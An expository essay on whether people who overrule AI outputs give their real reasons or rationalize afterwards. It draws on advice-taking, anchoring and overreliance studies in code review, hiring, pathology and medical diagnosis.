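# Does arguing against a model's reasoning clarify human judgment or produce rationalization?

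## The question, and what counts as a real reason

People who check the work of AI systems often see an answer together with a written account of the reasoning behind it. When they reject an answer, someone usually wants to know why. The reason they give may be what led them to reject it, or it may be something they put together afterwards, in good faith, to defend a verdict they had already reached. Arguing with the model's reasoning could help them identify what was bothering them, or it could give them material for defending a first impression. The difference matters to AI developers because they use people's verdicts and reasons to correct and train models.

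An *overseer* is a person who judges a model's output and whose verdict helps determine whether the output is accepted or corrected, or helps train the model. Regulators tend to define the role more narrowly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. A paid rater who scores answers for a training set never steps in, but she is also an overseer because her scores shape the model.

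A model's *displayed reasoning* is the text it shows as its reasons, which may or may not be what produced the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a rationale can be coherent and persuasive without identifying where the choice came from. The overseer's reasons may also not be what produced their judgment.

### One rejected code change

Software teams review each other's changes before adding them to the shared code. Shen, Zhang and Wang note in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) that AI agents now write code faster than people can review it, so teams add AI reviewers. These reviewers usually give a verdict and some findings. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), the model lists the bugs it sees and ends with one line, which is either APPROVE, or NEEDS_CHANGES followed by a short summary of the worst problem.

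Suppose an agent has changed an online shop's payment code so that the server tries again when the bank does not answer. A reviewing model recommends approval. Its displayed reasoning is that all the tests pass, the new code handles a timeout, and no other part of the program has to change. A human reviewer reads this and the code, rejects the change, and writes, "The retry loop has no upper limit. If the bank's server stays down, it will run forever."

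The disagreement is not strange, since a patch can pass a benchmark's tests and still fail stronger ones. Shen and colleagues call such patches "plausible but wrong". The open question is what happened between her reading and her writing.

Perhaps she got to the loop, looked for the line that ends it, found none, and decided on the spot. She would have approved if there had been a limit. In that case, her objection is the real reason for her decision.

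Perhaps she had already decided to reject the change before she could point to a faulty line, because it was long, touched payments, and seemed careless. She then had to give a reason in the comment box, so she went back through the code to find one and noticed that the loop has no limit. The flaw is real, but she found it only because she had to write a reason.

Or her verdict came from something other than the code. Last week the same tool approved a change that broke the checkout page, and she was inclined to refuse as soon as she saw the tool's name. She objected that the loop had no limit, an objection one could make to almost any loop. She hadn't opened the settings file, which stops the loop after five attempts.

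*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about code changes written by people and by AI. They said they were more willing to withhold approval from an AI's change when uncertainty remained, but their technical reasons for stopping a review stayed largely the same. Authorship may influence the decision, with reviewers then citing the usual technical reasons to justify it. Or the same flaw may deserve more weight when no colleague vouches for the code. A survey of reported judgments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

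Larger collections of written objections have the same limit. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) gathered 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, along with the developers' replies. They sorted the rejections into five kinds: the developer had chosen the compromise on purpose, preferred another style, didn't think the flagged issue was a problem, had already dealt with it, or considered it out of scope. One developer answered a warning about missing error handling with "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." That may well be why he ignored the warning, but he may also have been tired of the tool that day. The researchers based their sorting on the replies and the code, which don't record his state of mind.

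### Faithful reasons and sound reasons

A *real ground* is a consideration that caused the overseer's verdict. Without it, the verdict would have been different or less firm. A *rationalization* is a reason that did not cause the verdict but was produced afterward to defend it. A stated reason is *faithful* if it matches the real ground. It is *sound* if it supports the verdict, whether or not it caused the verdict.

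Philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a finance minister introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If she cites obesity in public, she gives a good reason for the tax, but not the reason she introduced it.

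AI researchers adopted the word "faithful" to describe explanations of models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible when it convinces people. Soundness differs from plausibility, because people can accept a mistaken objection or remain unconvinced by a correct one.

The two properties vary independently, and the reviewer's comment about the loop can fall into any of the four cells.

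| | Sound: the loop has no limit | Unsound: the settings file limits the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | She saw that the limit was missing and rejected the change because of it. | She rejected the change because she believed the limit was missing, but she had not opened the settings file. |
| **Unfaithful** | She rejected the change on a vague impression and found the missing limit while writing her comment. | She rejected the change because she distrusts the tool, then alleged a missing limit without checking. |

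The objection is worded identically in all four. Anyone can check whether it is sound by opening the settings file, but rereading the code won't show whether it is faithful.

Faithfulness is also harder to pin down than the table suggests, because a judgment can have two reasons that are each sufficient. Suppose the reviewer also noticed that the change writes card numbers to a log file, and that either flaw alone would have made her refuse. She would still refuse if only one were fixed, so neither would count as a ground under a crude test that checks whether removing a flaw changes her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, which surveys theories of what it takes for a belief to rest on a reason, compares such cases to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either set would hold it up. Kevin McCain's theory, one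 of those it covers, sets redundant causes aside before asking whether a change in this one would change the belief. For the reviewer, this means asking whether fixing the loop would have changed her decision if the log file had been clean.

A reason can also sustain a verdict that it didn't originally cause. Once the reviewer who went looking for something to write has found the loop, she may stop caring about her vague impression. The missing limit did not produce her first "no", but it may be a real reason for the "no" she submits ten minutes later. Whether her comment is faithful depends on which "no" it is supposed to explain.

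Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, use "rationalization" in a narrower sense that requires more than a late reason. Some factor with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest or dislike, must make the person favour the conclusion and then bias her search for justifications. She must also sincerely accept the justification, at least for the moment, so a deliberate lie does not qualify. Their two diagnostic questions apply easily to the reviewer. If the loop had turned out to be fine, would she have stayed just as sure, whether or not she found another complaint? If she had not wanted to reject the change, would the missing limit have seemed reason enough to reject it? Answering yes to the first and no to the second suggests rationalization but does not prove it, because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds a strong reason.

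On this narrower account, prior suspicion can be legitimate. Their example is a study by an ice cream manufacturers' lobby which finds that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader has good grounds to expect a flaw and look for it. Likewise, if the reviewing tool has a record of approving faulty payment code, the reviewer's distrust is evidence, and she is not rationalizing in their sense when she looks for a defect. But if distrust decided her verdict and her comment mentions only the loop, the comment is still unfaithful. The wider definition suits oversight better because that omission matters most to anyone who has to act on her comment.

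### Useful but unfaithful, faithful but bad

A loop's missing limit is a real flaw however the reviewer came to notice it, and the author can repair it, which benefits the shop. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, adds that a person may have rationalized even if their justification is sound.

Explaining an act after the fact may also have longer-term benefits. Summers (2016), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, grants that people often do not know why they act, but argues that something would be lost if they stopped explaining themselves. Someone who gives a reason endorses it as a good one in general, and so comes under some pressure to act on it again. In his example, a person stops eating meat because a friend did, tells others the reason is ethical, comes to find the ethical reasons convincing, and ends up acting on them. A reviewer who has objected to unlimited retries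 will find it awkward to approve them next week in a change by a colleague she likes. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, goes further and suggests that inventing reasons after an act, and then adopting them, may usefully transfer information. If he is right, a reviewer's unexplained unease could contain information worth extracting.

In the next round, the author adds the limit and resubmits, and the reviewer, who never cared about the limit, says no again and gives a new reason. Schwitzgebel and Ellis count this among the harms of rationalization, which impedes the exchange of reasons between well-meaning people and leaves the rationalizer more confident than she should be.

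A reason can faithfully report why someone made a decision and still do nothing to justify it. "I rejected this because I don't trust the tool" may be completely accurate even if the person's distrust rests on one bad afternoon. The report is still useful because a manager can learn from it what needs fixing. Similarly, the reviewer who overlooked the settings file stated the belief that actually led to her verdict, so if a colleague corrects that belief, her verdict will change. If she had stated a belief that hadn't influenced her, correcting it would have changed nothing.

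### Why anyone asks for the reason

Organisations ask overseers for reasons to catch errors, hold the overseer accountable and instruct the model. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes items related to all three purposes. It has EU institutions check whether they record and analyse every override of a system's decision, keep decision logs, can trace each decision to its underlying grounds, and incorporate user feedback into retraining or system updates.

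Soundness is enough for catching errors. In *Adversarial Review*, a second model checks whether every issue flagged in the first model's code review is a real bug and whether the review missed any. Both checks concern the code, so a team that only wants working software can ignore what prompted the first model to flag an issue.

Accountability requires faithful reasons, because an auditor reads a log of rejections to learn whether the overseer decides on proper grounds. Sound but unfaithful reasons would hide the fact that an overseer refuses everything from one vendor. In a case by Keith Lehrer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent of a murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated and correct argument for the client's innocence, but the argument alone could never have persuaded him. Lehrer thought the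 argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, while Alvin Goldman replied that a belief based solely on the cards is not even justified. The court needs only the argument, but anyone deciding whether to trust the lawyer's next opinion also needs to know about the cards.

How faithful a disclosure needs to be can depend on its purpose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this for adverse action notices, in which a lender tells an applicant why it refused their application. It argues that the explanation's form, the rules on what the lender must disclose and the disclosure's purposes can all help justify a particular measure of faithfulness.

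Instructing a model is the most demanding use of a stated reason. A correction to a single answer only has to be sound, but training is meant to carry over to new cases, and there a model can learn different things from the verdict and the reason. If the reviewer rejects work out of distrust but comments on its loops, a model trained on her comments learns to limit its loops, and she goes on rejecting its work. A model trained on her verdicts learns whatever she was really reacting to. This is already a practical problem. CodeRabbit, as Lin and colleagues describe it, stores "Learnings" that include explicit feedback from developers. If a developer dismisses a comment about error handling out of irritation but says the code is only a prototype, he may be teaching the tool to stop commenting on error handling.

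### Overseeing models that know more

The code reviewer could have opened the settings file. Research on *scalable oversight* deals with overseers who may have no such option. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of the problem as supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that the models' advantage may lie less in computing power than in facts about the world that people have not learned. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says that oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning she is assessing. Even if such an overseer's objection is faithful, she may be unable to tell whether it is sound.

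*Consultancy* is the simplest arrangement. One model argues for an assigned answer, and a judge questions it before deciding. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline, typically assigning the model the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same situation. This includes the code reviewer, although nobody assigned her model its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a variant called open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose.

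In *debate*, two models argue for opposed answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, and notes that the judge can be a person or a weaker model. The aim is to give supervisors better training signals than they could produce alone. This depends on true arguments being systematically more persuasive to the judge than false ones, which needs to be tested by experiment.

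A *critique* is a written account of the flaws in a model's output, by a person or another model. *LLM Wardens* (2026) lists training models to critique other models' work, such as code, among the proposed approaches to scalable oversight. A critic's job differs from a debater's, and in the set-up of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) the critic is closer to a verifier than to an advocate. The reviewer's two sentences about the loop are also a critique, and a developer could train a model on them.

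These methods differ in who argues and for what, but an overseer using any of them may already know which answer the model favours, as the code reviewer did when she read the word APPROVE before any of the code. Recchia and colleagues think judges in important real settings will plausibly see the output before or during their evaluation, or at least have a belief about what it is. They add that someone hired to evaluate a model may assume it is highly competent.

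## How a model's answer shifts a judgment before anyone argues

The model's verdict may change the code reviewer's own before she finds anything to object to. Psychologists usually study such shifts with numbers, because the difference between two numbers measures how far a person's judgment has moved.

### Measuring the shift

The standard set-up is the *judge-advisor system*. A participant, called the judge, estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an estimate from an advisor, which may be another person, a group or an algorithm. Finally, she estimates the quantity again and may repeat her first answer.

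In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv had 30 students guess the years of 15 historical events, including the opening of the Suez Canal. On a second pass through the list, they saw their own first guess and another student's on the screen, then gave a final answer. He paid a bonus for each final answer with a smaller error than average.

The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

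weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a code change contains a bug at 30%. She then sees the reviewing model's estimate of 70% and revises hers to 45%. She has moved 15 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the model's, so the weight she gave the model's estimate is 15/40, or 0.375. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the model, 0.5 that she moved halfway, and 1 that she adopted its estimate.

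The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A tiny revision then produces a huge weight, and if the two are equal, the formula divides by zero. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, found that their results on near and distant advice reversed in two of three experiments when they left such outliers in. Researchers also tend to count a move away from the advice as a zero, which pushes the average up. The average can also fail to match any individual's behavior. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, note that weights typically pile up at 0 and 1, so a mean of 0.4 may come from a group in which many people ignored the advice and others copied it.

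With those cautions, the averages are fairly consistent. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way toward the advice. They moved 32% when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The difference between high and neutral is well supported, but the one between low and neutral is less certain, because it was significant in the statistical model (p = 0.037) while the paper's discussion treats the two as equal. There were also signs that studies finding low weights had gone unpublished, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

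They found that the advisor's reputation was the only factor that independently predicted the weight people gave the advice across all the studies, so what an overseer has heard about a model may matter a good deal. They also found that when the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, compared with 35% on questions with a definite answer. Much of what overseers judge, such as whether an essay is helpful or a design is sensible, is closer to the uncertain kind.

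However, the meta-analysis covers only numerical estimates. An overseer who has to approve or reject gives no number, and the same move from 30% to 45% would change her verdict only if her threshold lies between those two numbers.

### Why people hold back

If two people make independent and equally good guesses, the average of the two is usually more accurate than either, because their errors partly cancel. It therefore makes sense to give an equally good advisor a weight of about 0.5, and a better one more. People usually give less. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls this *egocentric discounting*. Yaniv's students gave their advisors an average weight of 0.27, although the advisors were about as accurate as they were. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

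Yaniv attributes the discount to judges knowing the reasons for their own estimates but not for the advisor's. A judge who weighs each opinion by the evidence she can find for it will give her own more weight, even if she has no wish to favour herself. People who know more should therefore discount advice more, because they can recall more support for their own answers. Yaniv found this pattern among the students he tested. The better-informed half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33.

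He preferred this explanation to ones based on vanity or loyalty to earlier decisions. His students typed their answers in private, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify anything, so they had little to lose by changing their minds. That is a good argument about his experiment, but it applies poorly to oversight, where an overseer often signs her verdict and has to defend it in writing. Loyalty to a first verdict could well be stronger there than in the laboratory.

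Other researchers put more weight on how people see themselves and their advisors. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* starts from the hypothesis that people discount advice because they are confident in their own judgment and have little trust in the advisor. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people tended to average when they combined other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when they revised their own. Their participants overrated themselves, which seems to explain part of the discounting, but they still discounted advice after the researchers had accounted for that.

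The most direct challenge to Yaniv is *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each answer again beside someone else's. On one question, they labelled an arbitrary number as the participant's own answer and presented the participant's real first answer as advice. If people favour their own opinion because they remember the reasons for it, they should have favoured the advice here. The 76 people who did not report noticing the switch gave the advice a weight of only 0.39, so they leaned towards the arbitrary number they believed was theirs.

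They did lean less than usual, since on the honest questions the weight was 0.23. Repetition might explain this, because people tend to trust a number they have seen before. In a second experiment, both numbers on the doctored questions were ones the participant had given earlier, and the weight fell to 0.26. People told to answer as fast as possible discounted just as much, which counts against the idea that they were inventing support for "their" number on the spot. But the instruction only cut the time per answer from 6.3 to 5.4 seconds, which may still be enough to think of something.

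Trouche and colleagues conclude that people discount what others tell them by default, because others may have different interests, but that trust or a good argument can override this default. Their conclusion may apply less to an overseer who has worked out her own reasons. Someone who has spent half an hour reading code has plenty of detailed reasons for her judgment, unlike most people guessing the life expectancy in Brazil.

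Having an opinion can make people worse at using others' estimates, even if nobody asks for that opinion. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) showed people six estimates of the calories in a food. Some people knew which food it was, while others saw only a letter in place of its name, so they could not form an opinion. This second group was more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories against 76, because they weighed the six estimates more evenly. They were also less confident. Nobody had recorded a first estimate, so knowing the food's name was enough to make people favour some estimates over others.

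### What should happen when the advice comes with reasons

If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, they should give a model's answer more weight when the model displays reasoning. On Yaniv's account, this should happen whether or not the reasoning produced the answer, because the weight depends on how much support the overseer can find for the answer. If Trouche and colleagues are right, the reasoning should add weight only when the overseer finds it strong. They cite several experiments in which people discounted advice less once they could exchange arguments, which fits both views.

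Kumar and colleagues asked participants to estimate the number of objects in a jar, then showed them an advisor's estimate and the angle from which the advisor had viewed the jar. Participants gave the advice more weight when the advisor had the better view, but still too little. The average weight was 0.38 to 0.39 for advisors they believed were human and 0.46 to 0.49 for advisors they believed were AI, although people had made all the estimates. A viewing angle is not an argument, though, and every participant saw the angle, so the experiment did not measure the effect of disclosing it.

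Yaniv assumes that a judge has access to her own reasons, but Hütter and Ache point out that people who judge by intuition often have no concrete reasons available, or construct them afterwards. An overseer who feels only a vague unease may find the model's reasons easier to state than her own.

### Anchoring on the first number

The judge in these experiments usually has an opinion before seeing the advice. An overseer who opens a task with the model's answer already on the screen may not have one yet, so the model's answer can become the starting point. *Anchoring* is the tendency of a later judgment to shift toward a value or answer seen earlier.

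Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a classic experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10 and 45 among people who saw 65.

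Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed an *anchoring index*, which divides the difference between the two groups' median answers by the difference between the anchors. Here it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the median answers were as far apart as the anchors. Unlike the weight of advice, the index doesn't require a first estimate, but it does require two groups who saw different numbers.

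A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is a mistake. A model's answer usually carries some information, so an overseer who moves towards it may be reasoning well. The concern is movement beyond what the model's reliability justifies. Weight of advice measures only the total movement, so it cannot separate the justified part from the excess.

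Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2006) added that people stop once they reach a value that seems plausible. A reviewer who starts from the model's 70% might stop at 50%, although 20% would have seemed just as plausible if she had started from zero. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* explains egocentric discounting in a similar way, with the judge's own first estimate as the anchor, and notes that this explanation and Yaniv's can both be true.

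The other account is about memory. Asking a reviewer whether the chance of a bug is 70% brings to mind facts that would make 70% right, such as the last time this part of the program broke, and those facts are then easier to recall when she makes her own estimate. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2000) found support for this by asking people whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below a given figure, which was either high or low. People recognised words about summer faster after the high figure and words about winter faster after the low one.

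The two accounts have different consequences for the reasons an overseer gives. If she merely stops adjusting too soon, she may still have a fair sample of the evidence in mind. If the anchor influences what she remembers, the evidence she recalls is lopsided. Each fact she cites may be true and may really have moved her, but she thought of it because of the model's number. The "consider-the-opposite" remedy, which asks people to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong, is meant to correct this lopsided recall.

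### Pathologists with an AI estimate on the screen

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system's estimate pulls specialists' judgments toward it. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than fifteen years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

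Experts gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51, with 0.48 when there was no countdown and 0.54 when there was. In a regression predicting each final estimate from the expert's earlier one and the AI's, the expert's own estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

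The AI helped on average. Without the countdown, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But some DNA tests need at least 25% tumour cells, and the experts followed the AI in moving their estimates across that threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgment in 38.

Rosbach and colleagues calculated the 0.51 differently from the ordinary weight of advice. They divided the size of the expert's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate, ignoring direction. Suppose an expert first said 30%, the AI's estimate was also 30%, and two weeks later the expert said 40%. The formula gives 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5, even though the expert moved away from the AI's estimate. People rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart, and no comparison group repeated the task without the AI, so ordinary inconsistency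 could account for part of the 0.51.

The regression is better evidence because it takes direction into account. It may still overstate the AI's influence, since an expert who looks more carefully the second time will move towards the truth, and so towards an accurate AI. However, the influence was still present, though weaker, when the AI's estimate was worse than the expert's own. The AI's explanations were also on the screen, so the study measures the combined effect of an answer and its explanations.

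### The part of the judgment nobody argues about

Suppose the reviewer whose estimate went from 30% to 45% had never written down the 30%. She opened the code change with the model's 70% already on the screen, read the code and settled on 45%. In a comment box for explaining why she disagrees with the model, she writes that another function already checks the input the model flagged.

Her comment explains why her estimate of 45% is 25 points below the model's 70%. It doesn't mention that her estimate is also 15 points above the 30% she would have reached alone, and she has no reason to think of that gap because she never formed the lower estimate. Yet her judgment rests partly on the model's number. If her team holds back any change with more than a 40% chance of a bug, that number decided the outcome. The team holds back the change, and the only recorded reason is an argument that it is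 safer than the model estimated.

The experiments above do not directly test whether reviewers would report the pull. Yaniv's students did not have to justify their answers, and Rosbach and colleagues collected estimates and confidence ratings, not explanations. But the way the pull works explains why it would go unreported. An anchoring index compares people who saw different numbers, and each reviewer sees only one. To find her own 15 points, she would have needed to record a judgment before seeing the model's answer.

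Once she has submitted 45%, it becomes her opinion. In the next round she may discount the model's advice to keep that number, even though it came partly from the model. Participants in a study by Trouche and colleagues likewise discounted advice to keep numbers that had never been theirs.

A reviewer's strong objection to a model's answer does not show that she resisted its influence. Yaniv cites research on persuasion in which people began to argue back or disparage the source as a message became more extreme. In one of his own experiments, advice lay either 15 to 20 years or 70 to 75 years from the student's first guess. The better-informed students gave the near advice a weight of 0.31 and the distant advice 0.23, but they moved about five or six years towards the near advice and about 17 towards the distant advice. A reviewer who writes a page against a model's estimate may therefore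 have moved further towards it than a colleague who found little to dispute.

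## What reading the model's reasoning does to the reader's own judgment

If Yaniv's account is right, a model's answer should influence people more when they can also see its reasoning. That would help an overseer if the reasoning made correct answers more persuasive than wrong ones. If it made all answers more persuasive, it would also increase *overreliance* (accepting a model's output when it is wrong). Several recent experiments have compared people who saw only a model's answer with people who also saw reasons for it.

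### A fact the model did not have

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people online to act as hiring managers. Using ten past decisions as a guide, participants decided whether to hire a candidate scored from 1 to 5 on education and experience. They then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been given the same ten decisions, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, first or final.

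After twenty candidates, participants also got a score for personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. This score had the largest weight in the formula that generated the correct answers, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. The researchers told participants that the model never had this score. They also designed the task so that the model was more accurate than people without the score and less accurate than people with it. Participants therefore had good reason to overrule the model more often in the second phase.

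One group saw a spinner and the words "AI is thinking", then the recommendation with no reasoning. A second group saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from first phase to second | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

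All three groups used the third score and agreed with the model less once they had it. But agreement fell less among people who saw reasoning, and their accuracy improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made participants rely less on what they knew. The effect is modest, at about four more decisions per hundred that agreed with the model. The gain in accuracy may also have been smaller partly because people who saw reasoning had less room to improve. They were already slightly more accurate in the first phase because they followed the model when its judgments were more accurate than their own.

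Recording a first decision on every candidate, which the code reviewer who settled on 45% had not done, did not protect them.

Three paragraphs of reasoning also persuaded people no more than one did. If participants had been weighing the arguments, the two extra paragraphs should have persuaded them further, unless the first was the strongest or people skipped the rest. They may instead have taken the presence of reasoning as a sign that the model was competent. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that an apparent explanation can raise trust even when its content is random.

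A person who looks in the model's text for reasons to disagree may miss reasons the text leaves out. In one example, the model advised against a candidate who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The model's first paragraph cited a past candidate with the same experience and much better education whom the employer had turned down, and the other two also compared education and experience with past cases. A participant could dispute these comparisons, but the best reason to hire someone like this might be a 5 for personality fit, which the model could not mention. Participants did not have to give reasons for their decisions, so the experiment cannot show how often they missed one in this way.

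The participants also read only shortened versions of Gemini's reasoning, which the researchers produced with a language model because the full text was too long. For the three-paragraph version, they asked the model for three reasons that supported the final decision, written as if the author were still working it out. The one-paragraph version had to end in a clear decision and could not call the case difficult. The experiment therefore tested a one-sided argument presented as deliberation. The results may not apply to raw reasoning, which often includes hesitation and inconsistency that might warn a reader that the answer is shaky. They are more likely to apply to commercial products, which commonly show abbreviated reasoning.

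### Reasons for turning a proposal down

The hiring task had a formula that made every decision right or wrong, but overseers also judge work that has no such formula. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real entries to a global health challenge should advance to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

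Screeners who had AI help, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or when it recommended a fail on objective criteria, which concern facts that a screener can check. When it recommended a fail on subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

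A likely explanation is that a screener can settle a factual question by looking at the application, so the rationale adds little. She can't look up whether an idea is original enough, so the rationale may be the most definite thing she has. *Bailey and colleagues'* meta-analysis found that advice in general influences people more on such questions.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, report a similar effect on moral dilemmas. Participants heard recorded answers, supposedly from an AI, that contradicted common moral norms. Those who also heard a sentence or two of ethical justification conformed more than those who heard only the answers, and nearly as much as people facing six actors who all agreed. However, the measure is hard to interpret because it defines conformity as closeness to the answers of a control group that faced no pressure.

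Lane and colleagues also tracked the screeners' mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended a fail on objective criteria were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given its rationale. Reading closely may have led them to disagree, but the researchers note that they may instead have been gathering material to justify a decision against the AI. The click data fit both explanations, as did the reviewer's comment about the loop.

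Following a recommendation more often is good if the recommendation is right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that screeners given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those without AI. Adding a rationale increased compliance but did not improve decisions, and it may have led screeners to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The two versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but neither found that the explanations helped. Both treat a panel of experts as correct, which is reasonable but less secure than a formula when the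 question is one of taste.

The newer version blames the rationales for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". An eye-tracking study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), supports part of this account. When advice came with an explanation, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. Yet they did not accept significantly more of the advice or feel more confident. People can apparently read an explanation instead of checking and still make the same decision they would have made without it.

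### Right and wrong answers alike

Testing whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad requires separating the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, did this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 real cases, giving probabilities for the possible diagnoses before and after seeing GPT-4's advice. Only some students saw GPT-4's explanations. The researchers paid students according to how accurate their probabilities were. GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time.

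Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues put the net benefit at 3.2 points, but this seems to leave out the losses:

gain from correct advice = 0.734 × 4.3 ≈ 3.2 points

loss from wrong advice = 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.2 points

net benefit ≈ 1.9 points

On these figures, explanations helped on average only because the model was usually right. If the two effects stayed the same size, the benefit would disappear once the model's accuracy fell to about 52%. Even with an accurate model, an overseer whose job is to catch mistakes would catch fewer of them if she read the explanations.

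The students trusted explained advice more when it was right than when it was wrong, but they trusted even the wrong advice too much. Their revisions implied that they took the advice to be 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, both above its true accuracy of 73.4%. Explanations had the largest effect on students who were initially unsure, who gained 13.8 points from correct advice and lost 14.4 from wrong advice. Students who were already confident hardly changed their answers. The students also underestimated how persuasive the explained advice would be, by 23%. People who don't expect an explanation to influence them may not think of it when they later give reasons for their verdict.

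Explanations between people do not always work this way. Khanna and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, in which people explained their answers to financial questions to each other. The explanations helped correct answers spread more than wrong ones, because explanations of correct answers tended to be richer and therefore more convincing. GPT-4 explains a wrong diagnosis about as fully as a right one, so readers lose that clue. Practising doctors may face the same difficulty. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of primary care physicians and lay people in which explanations did harm in some situations.

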